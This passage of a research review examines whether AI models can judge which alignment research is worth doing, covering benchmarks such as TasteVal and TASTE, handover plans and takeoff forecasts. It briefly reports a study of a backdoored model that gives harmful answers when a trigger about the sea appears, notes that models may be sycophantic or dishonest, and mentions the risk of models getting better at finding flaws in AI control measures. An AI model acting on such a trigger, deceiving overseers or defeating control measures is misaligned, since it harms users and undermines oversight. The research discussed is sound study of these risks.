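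The best experts still had habits that at least one strong model lacked. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Experts also usually changed one thing at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused a result. Researchers have written both rules down many times, so the model almost certainly knew them but was not in the habit of applying them. Its multiplier of 1.7 suggests this was not a serious handicap on these tasks, perhaps because scoring was quick and had little noise.

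Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify, and scoring a solution typically took less than ten minutes. To see how much this mattered, they withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant. No experts attempted these versions, so the models may not have fallen behind people working under the same conditions. Both models usually responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly tested its solutions on held-out training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. The better model therefore also seems to have been better at building a measure of progress, although it still had a goal that somebody else had chosen,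 which is easier than judging research without one.

Models have also done well on TasteVal without inventing much. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system compare 540 of the models' final solutions with the published literature. It found many new combinations of known techniques and some altered techniques, but no solution with an entirely new important component. About 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs contained no such component either. Similarly, 20% of the experts' solutions followed existing recipes, 72% combined published techniques and 8% modified one. The experts did not need to invent anything to do well on these tasks, so TasteVal cannot show whether they would be better than the models at research that requires invention.

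## AI systems judging which research is worth doing

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a problem and a way to score the answer, so the models did not have to decide what to work on. Other researchers have tested AI systems on that decision. It is harder to score, and most of these researchers used people's opinions or choices as the correct answer.

### Choosing between safety proposals

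In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton ran the test closest to alignment research. They measured how often a model and experienced researchers prefer the same safety research proposal.

The study started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and worked backwards to questions that might have prompted it. One question asked what research would help when defenses against prompt injection score well on a benchmark but fail against new attacks. After some filtering and additions, there were 45 questions, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each.

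Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored these 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also reported how confident they were. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

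| | Any level of confidence | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| after discussion | 49% | 68% |

Discussion alone did not improve agreement between researchers. Agreement clearly beat chance only when researchers had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident, and this result comes from just 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept the pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart and limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice in 77% of them.

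Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, scoring 60% on 92 pairs, with a 95% range of about 50% to 70%. The human score was 77% on 85 pairs, with a range of about 68% to 86%. The 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is probably real. However, the same proposals appear in several pairs, so all of these ranges are too narrow.

It is less clear that Fable 5 has any skill at this task. The 19 models scored from about 41% to 60%, and independent random guessing would typically produce scores from about 40% to 60%. However, Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which is some evidence that it was not just lucky. Researchers agreed with one another on 79% of a larger pool of such pairs, but the samples are too small to show whether the 10-point gap is real.

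If the 69% and the 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, far below chance. In these pairs both proposals answer the same question, and models tended to favor whichever one answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' agreement on these pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the gap therefore comes from models focusing too much on the question, which developers can probably correct more easily than poor judgment about research.

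The conditions also favored the human researchers. Each spent about ten minutes per proposal, including four minutes talking with a colleague, while the models worked alone.

### Taste or shared opinion

Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE measures agreement with researchers' opinions. A model could score badly because its judgments are poor or because they account for something the researchers missed. The human score of 77% applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because a researcher had a strong view about them. On unfiltered pairs, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance.

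This is some evidence against the view that taste comes from experience in the field. If a few years in AI safety gave people a shared sense of what is worth doing, they should have agreed more often from the start. Perhaps a few years are not enough, and some researchers were judging work outside their own specialty.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases and was unaware of relevant earlier work in only 9%. Experiments could settle the disagreements about facts, but researchers who want different things from a project may keep disagreeing no matter how much they know or how well they reason.

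*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts could tell which of two research ideas had worked better. Five natural language processing researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs of ideas, such as two ways to jailbreak a model. Each pair came from a conference paper, and the researchers were asked which idea had done better on that paper's benchmarks. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin flip. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised accuracy to 60%.

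The individual researchers agreed with the majority 75% of the time. Five people flipping coins would agree with it 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The researchers shared few opinions, and the opinions they shared did not predict the results, so matching them would have been a poor goal for an AI system.

Safety researchers might do better on their own field's proposals, but predicting results is only part of their job. They also have to judge whether a result would matter if it came out as hoped, which no benchmark score measures.

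### Proposing experiments and ranking them

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) relied less on opinion by running every experiment the models suggested. Kanke gave six models seven language processing papers that had appeared a few weeks earlier. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five cheap experiments per paper, ranked them, and estimated the chance that each result would pass a threshold the model had set. A separate AI agent ran the experiments, and three AI auditors examined the results.

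Of 415 proposed experiments, 194 counted as sound, valuable and new. About three in five of the experiments from the four larger models met all three criteria, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Luna's experiments were usually technically sound, as often as those of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38% of them produced useful evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's.

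The models did not show the same skill in ranking their own ideas. Their first choice was the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the ranking did only 3 percentage points better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first, with a 95% range from −8 to 15. The experiment therefore found no clear benefit from having a model compare its five ideas after writing them. The models may still have had some judgment, since the idea a model writes first may already be the one it thinks best.

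The model also tended to rank experiments higher when they were likely to pass. The first choice passed its threshold 47% of the time, and the last choice 29%. A researcher who ranks this way will have many successes but may learn less from them, because the results are easier to predict.

Studying the subject did not help the models forecast either. Each model had searched the literature and read the paper's code before making its forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions forecast about as accurately. The average forecast of all six models had a squared error of 0.179, slightly lower than the 0.192 for the models that had designed the experiments.

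Most of the 194 good experiments were fairly obvious. Only 73 went beyond the original paper with an idea that AI reviewers thought few researchers would have. Including experiments that fell short on soundness, value or novelty, the models proposed 126 such ideas, 84 of which came from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest compute multiplier in TasteVal, proposed 10, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed 7, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna proposed 13. Being good at reaching a given goal evidently does not make a model good at thinking of an unusual one. The Claude models may just have a different style, since reviewers recommended larger follow-up studies of their experiments more often than of Astra's and Sol's.

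AI models made all the quality judgments, and two of the three auditors were also models being tested. No human researchers attempted the task. Every experiment would run regardless of its rank, and the models had this information, so they had little incentive to rank carefully.

### Predicting what researchers do next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged AI-written research proposals against the later work of human researchers. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared these with over 11,000 papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

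One score measures overlap in citations. If a proposal cites 20 papers, the most similar human paper cites 30, and 5 are on both lists, the overlap is 5 out of 45, or 11%. The other score compares summaries of the ideas part by part, including the problem, approach and research plan, and gives more weight to parts that seldom match. The proposals reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another, which is only 11% to 14% on ideas.

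The six models were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon 375B. Several of these are small, cheap models, and none was among the most capable available when the study appeared in November 2026. The best models may therefore do much better than these percentages suggest.

The score is also a doubtful measure of the models' taste, because it puts them in nearly the opposite order from expert reviewers. Eleven experienced reviewers rated a sample of proposals and human papers without knowing which was which, and the three models that matched the most human ideas received the three lowest overall ratings. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most, and reviewers rated it 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, and reviewers rated it 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Perhaps a vague proposal matches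 more papers than a specific one.

Matching was somewhat informative within the sample. Reviewers expected human papers to succeed more often than AI proposals, by 26 points for work with no counterpart on the other side but only 15 points for matched pairs. However, reviewers correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals, so the review was not really blind. People also mostly publish ideas that worked, which gives the human papers an advantage on expected success.

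Models often chose the same problems as people, for much the same reasons, but rarely took the same approach. In one case, a large model lost time repeatedly loading parts of itself from slower memory. A human team retrained the model to reuse parts it had already loaded, while one of the AI proposals left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need next. Having the models write up to 17 times as many proposals closed little of the gap between their approaches and the human ones.

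A LessWrong post from July 2026, *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, describes a smaller test on four alignment papers. The experimenters hid everything except each paper's main finding and gave each model up to 64 guesses at the other experiments. Together, the models guessed all eight in one paper and two of seven in another.

The harder paper studied a language model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. The model behaved well in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned the sea. The five experiments that no model guessed all involved inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for bad behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it at other times. Even when the experimenters revealed one of the five, the models seldom found another. These models had been trained on a lot of alignment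 research but missed a connection between two parts of it.

But a good paper is only one of many that its authors could have written, and some of the models' other suggestions were sensible. One was to test whether a tester who did not know about the fish could discover the trained model's trigger. The stronger models had no clear advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored at least as well as the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers. A commenter pointed out that the original post wrongly listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorized a paper released after the model. The commenter did not think this error affected the results, but worried about the small number of papers and runs.

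### Decisions in the middle of a project

Researchers also use taste to choose the next step in a project that is under way. *When AI builds itself* tested models on this using records of Anthropic's researchers working with Claude. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models only what had happened up to then, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

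The improvement is informative, but the 64% win rate does not show that the model has better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a second researcher of equal ability would probably also win most of these comparisons. In a check on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to the same model, it would beat the researcher overall only if the researcher went wrong in more than about two-thirds of decisions.

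Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, studied the larger decision of where a project should go after its first results. They gave eight models the goal and findings of a machine learning paper and two possible next directions, one suggested in that paper and one taken from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

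The models saw each of the 80 pairs twice. They chose the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random answers, and the other direction both times in 15% to 36%. In a small pilot, ten people who saw each pair only once picked the authors' direction 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People outside a project often disagree with its authors too, so a model's disagreement is not necessarily a sign of bad taste.

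The models also disagreed with the authors in similar ways, which matters more for automated research. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least half of the eight models consistently preferred the other direction, even though the models came from five developers. They often favored testing whether a result holds at larger scale over new methods or applications. An organization that asks several companies' models what to research next may therefore get much the same advice from each. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may have different preferences.

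### Training a model to judge

Wen and colleagues showed that experts predict results badly, and they also trained a model to predict them. They collected 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results from conference papers, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them, and gave it a tool that finds and summarizes related papers. They tested the system on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

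With the search tool, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time before fine-tuning and 77% after. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with the same search tool and no fine-tuning, did about as badly as the original GPT-4.1. On the 45 difficult pairs that the experts judged, the fine-tuned system scored 64.4% and the experts scored 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs, so luck could account for much of it. Wen and colleagues also tried the system on 35 unpublished ideas whose results it could not have seen, and it was right 63.6% of the time.

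A system like this could score well by always choosing the newer idea, because authors usually publish a new method when it has beaten the old one. But the trained system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make it more likely to choose them.

The scores may understate the untrained models' ability. Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if the model's choice changed with the order. Random guessing scores 25% under this rule, so a model that scores 52% may still have some skill. Part of the gain from training may simply be more consistent answers.

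Most proposals never lead to an experiment with a clear winner, so Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on citations instead. They showed a model the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, and rewarded it for choosing the one with more citations. The training set had about 720,000 pairs. Training raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on this task from 69.7% to 82.7%. Its accuracy at predicting which papers peer reviewers would score more highly also rose, from 76.8% to 88.5%, although it had not trained on review scores.

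Citations are a questionable measure of quality. Tong and colleagues reduced the influence of reputation by comparing papers linked to the same researcher, and the trained models still did better than the untrained ones. But a paper on a fashionable topic will collect citations even if the whole field is mistaken. A model trained on citations in 1880, for example, might have recommended more research on the luminiferous aether. Important work can also go unnoticed for years.

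Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach other models to propose ideas. The larger of these models beat its untrained version in about four out of five comparisons, but AI models judged the comparisons and nobody tested the ideas.

### Ability, training or time to think

Of these experiments, Wen and colleagues' shows the effect of training most clearly. Training on the same examples raised GPT-4.1's score by about 25 points and the older GPT-3.5's by about 9, from 45% to 53.7%. The more able model seems to have gotten more out of the examples. This suggests that the effects of ability and field-specific training are closer to multiplicative than additive, since additive effects should have produced similar gains. But GPT-3.5 also knew less about recent research, so reasoning ability may not be the only difference between the models.

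In Tong and colleagues' results, final accuracy increased with size within the same family of models, from 61.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% with 32 billion, although the smallest models gained the most from training. The smallest started at 5.3%, which means that it nearly always changed its answer when the order changed, so it mostly had to learn to be consistent.

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without any training on citation pairs, almost the same as the best trained model. This is good support for the first position, at least for the task of recognizing what other researchers will cite. However, GPT-5.4 had presumably read many papers and some discussion of which ones mattered, so its advantage did not come from reasoning alone.

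Some of what the trained models learned was not specific to a field. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on computer science papers alone, its accuracy on physics rose by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 when they trained it on every field. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gains were 18.8 and 19.1 points. Training on computer science alone therefore produced about two-fifths of the full physics improvement in the first model and nearly all of it in the second, though part of the improvement may again be consistency.

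General ability looks less helpful when models' judgments are compared with those of safety researchers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of a related skill, reasoning about questions that experiments cannot settle. In the main test, which has 60% of the weight, models rate 1,461 arguments about subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. Epoch AI reports this score as the correlation between a model's ratings and those of experts. Another test measures whether a model's beliefs are consistent (for example, it should never consider A and B together more likely than A alone), and the third measures whether it can answer questions in decision theory.

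Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024. Claude Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6. Emery Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so the main test partly measures agreement with one researcher, although others who rated some of the same arguments largely agreed.

There is no sign so far that models with better conceptual reasoning have better taste in safety research. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 on the index, which tests how well models judge arguments, but it scored near chance on TASTE, which tests how well they judge proposals. Fable 5 came first on TASTE. However, TASTE has only 92 pairs, so the order of the models on it could easily be luck.

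Longer reasoning helped in some tests but not in others. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. The gain amounts to about 11 pairs. None of the other four models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved in both formats. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using examples it had generated itself. It scored about 48%, compared with 77% when it learned only the correct answers. They suspect the examples were poor, since the model that wrote them performed close to chance. Alternatively, the model trained only on answers may have learned something like an expert's tacit knowledge, which let it recognize promising ideas without being able to explain why.

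Showing models the researchers' past preferences on TASTE helped some models but not others. Models that saw these examples often relied on crude rules, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. A few examples in a prompt are much weaker than training, so this result does not rule out learning taste from experts.

Field-specific training therefore has the best evidence, and it seems to work better in more able models. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability", one that models lack for a time and then acquire. That is plausible where training data exists. Wen and colleagues had thousands of experiments with known winners, and Tong and colleagues had decades of citations, but nobody has a comparable record of which conceptual alignment proposals turned out to be right. Developers could train on experts' opinions instead, but the ten researchers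 who supplied judgments for TASTE hardly agreed with one another until Baig and colleagues set most of those judgments aside.

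## What the answer changes in plans to hand over alignment research

Developers already have to decide which parts of alignment research to give to AI systems and how many specialists to keep. The best division of labor depends on what limits the work, which could be general reasoning ability, domain expertise or the capacity to check results, so two developers with the same models could reasonably decide differently.

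### Who would do what

Under all three positions, agents can run experiments now if people have defined a failure, built several benchmarks for it and kept another hidden from the agents. For other tasks, the positions lead to different plans. The table shows what each position implies, though people who hold it might disagree about the details.

| Main limit on the work | Hand over now | Keep for people | What human experts would do afterwards |
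|---|---|---|---|
| general ability | experiments, literature reviews and first attempts at vague problems | the choice of overall goals | state the goals and answer occasional questions |
| expertise and taste | experiments on problems that experts have chosen | choosing problems and interpreting surprising results | choose problems, train successors and teach models their judgment |
| checking | as much work as people can check | the overall safety assessment | build benchmarks, look for hidden errors and review results |

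Someone who thinks general ability is enough would give agents vague problems early, if only to find out what they can do. If the results were poor, they would try again with the next model before hiring a specialist. They would also expect AI systems to take over benchmark design before long. A laboratory that followed this plan could save a lot of money on specialists, but it would then lack the people most likely to notice if the plan was wrong.

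Someone who thinks expertise must be acquired would worry about where the next experts will come from, because researchers develop taste partly by running experiments that fail, and agents are taking over those experiments. A laboratory might therefore have junior researchers run some projects themselves as training, even though an expert's run in Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark cost about 30 times as much as the best model's.

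Experts would also have to teach their judgment to models, which is slow. When Cooper and colleagues tested how well models judge arguments, they had four to six people rate each of about 50 arguments and then discuss them for seven to eight hours in total. At that rate, discussing all 1,461 arguments in the test would have taken more than 200 hours.

If checking is the main limit, it makes sense to hand over less than the models can do. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 20 to choose the question, 60 to run experiments and 20 to check the results. Agents that run the experiments ten times as fast cut the project to 46 days. Doubling their speed saves only three more days, whereas halving the time spent on checking saves ten. If the faster agents produce three times as many results, checking them all takes 60 days and the project takes 86.

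A laboratory in this situation should spend more on ways to check work. One partial method is to test whether a model's beliefs are consistent, which people can do without knowing the right answers. Cooper and colleagues used a model to generate nearly 14,000 consistency tests and approved 567 by hand. They treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust the model's reasoning about those questions by default. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the reasoning can be trusted, because a model can be consistently wrong.

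Carlsmith would start with research that people can check and use it to help automate conceptual research. People who hold any of the three positions could accept this order, but they would probably disagree about when to begin the conceptual part. Someone who thinks ability is the limit might begin once models score well on general reasoning. Others would wait until models match experienced researchers at finding flaws in old proposals, or until there is proof that human reviewers can catch errors planted in AI-written research.

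### What laboratories do now

Current practice is closest to the middle row of the table. At OpenAI, for example, people still set the priorities. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in 2026 that it had not seen any of four laboratories rely on agents to set research agendas.

METR's finding is informative but limited, because an outside observer might not notice if an agent drafted most of an agenda and a manager approved it. Laboratories may also keep these decisions for people out of caution or habit, even where a model would do well. But there is some evidence that agents were not ready. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026, cited by Cooper and colleagues, described agents as having much worse judgment and reliability than human experts. According to published anecdotes, the same agents were exceptionally strong on problems where progress was easy to verify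 and they could try many approaches.

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up the work are about coding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites surveys in which Anthropic staff estimated a speedup of about 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. The two groups may not be comparable, because the first survey covered heavy users of Claude's coding tool. The forecasters also suspect that staff overestimate the benefit. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Even with a very large coding speedup, a laboratory could still need people to decide what to build.

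### Research taste in forecasts

The value of research taste also affects how much time a developer has for the handover. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, and automating research taste makes each experiment more valuable because the company chooses better directions and learns more from the results. Research effort in the model is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. Once AI does all the coding, computing power limits how many experiments the company can run, so further gains come mostly from taste.

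In the model, improvements also get harder to find. Software efficiency, *S*, is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If computing power and the rate of experiments stay fixed, the growth rate of *S* is proportional to taste divided by *S*ᵝ. The larger β is, the faster improvements get harder to find.

Taste improves as the AI does. If every doubling of *S* brings *m* doublings of taste, taste is proportional to *S* to the power *m*, and the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S* to the power *m* − β. When *m* is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity, because better taste can sustain the acceleration without more computing power or better coding. Progress eventually slows as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

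Small differences in *m* greatly change how long repeated doublings take. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *m* is 0.2 above β, each further doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the first ten take about 6 years. If *m* is 0.2 below β, each takes 15% longer than the one before, and the first ten take about 20 years.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurement of taste into this model. They started from the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, under which taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They replaced that rate with the one they measured on TasteVal, where taste had doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. This raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Superintelligence here means AI that, at virtually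 all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations and do not offer them as forecasts. The calculation assumes that the recent trend will continue and that it applies to research on a far larger scale than their single-GPU experiments. It also assumes that the skills they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. The 4.6-point figure is also uncertain, and its 95% range of 3.1 to 8.8 includes the 8 points that Kokotajlo had already assumed.

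The forecasters reacted more cautiously to early results from this research. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland raised his estimate of how fast automated taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and Brendan Halstead also took the results into account in his estimate of 2.69. Kokotajlo kept his estimate at 3, which was already higher than the others.

How research is divided between people and AI can also change the forecast. Jaffe and Sherburn applied their figure to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, assuming that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. In that case, AI progress sustained itself across most of the plausible range for the return to better researchers. When a third of research spending still went to people, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30%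 of spending.

### Which trend to use

The forecast also depends on how one measures taste. TasteVal's compute multiplier rewards speed, while its final score measures only the finished solution's quality. The bracketed figures in the table are 95% ranges.

| Measure on TasteVal | Doubling time | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|
| compute multiplier since December 2025 | 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) | 16 times (5 to 130) |
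| compute multiplier before then | 14.0 months (6.6 to 54) | 1.8 times (1.2 to 3.5) |
| final score, whole period | 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) | 1.8 times (1.3 to 2.7) |

A year at the fast rate therefore brings about nine times as much growth as a year at the slow rate, although both rates describe the same models on the same tasks. The fast rate is also based on less than a year of model releases.

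The compute multiplier may be the more useful measure for a company that wants better AI sooner. But a safety fix often has to reach a certain standard, and then the final score probably matters more. If the standard is to stop 95% of prompt injections, a method that stops 90% falls short even if it was found sixteen times as fast.

Progress at predicting experiments is slower still. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked what score each experiment would get. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation seems to allow. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. Prediction matters for the handover because a researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not have to use computing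 power to run it.

### Why alignment may not keep up

None of these trends comes from conceptual alignment research, since TasteVal's tasks have quick scoring and a fixed goal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the older and newer models' multipliers fell by similar proportions, so there is no evidence here that progress is slower on tasks with less clear scoring, though the experiment covered only two models.

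Cooper describes two features of safety work that are harder to reproduce in a benchmark: much of it concerns AI systems more capable than any human, for which there is no obvious comparison, and people may have to get some of it right the first time. Even so, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated in August 2026 that models would begin to approach the ceiling of the Conceptual Reasoning Index's main test, on judging arguments, about a year later. But judging an argument that someone has already written down is only part of conceptual research.

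In a reply to a reader, Carlsmith said it was very possible that research on AI capabilities is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. He therefore considers restraint in building more capable AI extremely important, even if alignment research can also be automated. Without restraint, a developer with excellent automated researchers could produce a much more capable model before anyone knows how to assess it.

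There are also reasons to expect alignment to do better than this. Many useful alignment experiments take minutes or hours, so agents that still fail at month-long projects could do them. Unsolved alignment problems might also delay capability research. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Halstead finds it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will be the last obstacle to automating a company's coding, because people cannot fully hand over work to agents whose reports they don't trust. Companies would then have a strong commercial reason to solve at least that part of the problem.

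### Should developers train conceptual skill directly?

If conceptual research is likely to lag, developers could train models specifically for it. Cooper and colleagues argue that once models reduce AI risk as well as human experts do, their output might far exceed what people produce unaided. Much then depends on whether models gain this skill before dangerous ones, and selective training might change the order. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny also favor speeding up the relevant skills, and they add that handing over safety research is less risky while models are less capable.

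A critic argued in 2026 that this idea is a bad bet. Current models reason poorly about messy questions and are unreliable when there is no correct answer to check against. These weaknesses hold back general AI research as well as alignment, so fixing them would speed up both. The critic's main example is the discovery that models do better when told to think step by step, which looked like a modest way to get more careful answers but helped lead to reasoning models. Faster AI progress would also leave less time for work that better models can't speed up much, such as persuading legislators to support a pause.

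The critic also argues that trust is a tighter limit than skill. A model could be excellent at alignment research and still be sycophantic or dishonest, and people would be unwise to give such a model the most important work. The critic expects research skill to come with general progress anyway, but trustworthiness may not. For that reason, the critic would rather people work on alignment itself. Even so, the critic is unsure whether selective training would do more harm than good.

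The most detailed reply came from a researcher who had worked on a dataset for training or testing decision theory. The researcher's main point is that AI companies already put enormous effort into tasks they can score, such as programming and mathematics. A few outside researchers can add little there, but they might make a large difference to philosophy, which companies have neglected. The researcher compares this to teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few speakers. Good training data could make the model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without improving it much in English.

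The analogy is helpful but not conclusive, because a model that learns Ainu mostly learns a new way to express what it already knows, while a model that learns to judge philosophical arguments may learn something it can use elsewhere. The researcher accepts that some of the benefit will spread, but says capability researchers usually find that training on one kind of task does not carry over very far. Another commenter doubts that bringing models up to the level of human philosophers would lead to the next big advance in AI design.

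On trust, the researcher replied that current models are aligned well enough for ordinary improvements to make them more useful. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is much more helpful with empirical alignment research than Opus 4.1 was. This argument is convincing for work that people can check, but less so for conceptual work. The critic responded that in high-stakes research, an AI can't be a better safety researcher unless people can trust it.

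The researcher also named a risk that the critic had missed. Companies are not deliberately training models to find flaws in the measures meant to control AI, so outsiders who improved that skill could make models meaningfully more dangerous. In *Define measure and improve reasoning qualities*, weyxie complains that people who want better reasoning have not explained why it would favor safety over misuse. weyxie cites as an example the work of Caspar Oesterheld, who created the decision theory test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and a team at Redwood Research.

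The two sides seem to disagree partly about whether general ability is enough. If a single underlying ability drives both philosophy and AI research, the critic is right that training a model in one will improve it at the other. But in that case companies will produce good conceptual researchers without trying, and special training will do little good or harm. Special training matters most if models must learn conceptual skill separately, and then its side effects on AI research should also be smaller. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* raises a more extreme possibility, that current training in mathematics and code makes models worse at philosophy. If so, developers might get better conceptual work from a version saved partway through training.

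The critic would reconsider if someone showed that training had improved a narrow skill without using a method that works just as well for other skills. A developer could test part of this fairly cheaply by training a model on expert-rated arguments and comparing it with an unmodified copy. If the trained model did much better on new philosophical arguments but no better at choosing AI experiments, the skills would be at least partly separate. The test would not show whether anyone should trust the trained model with conceptual research.
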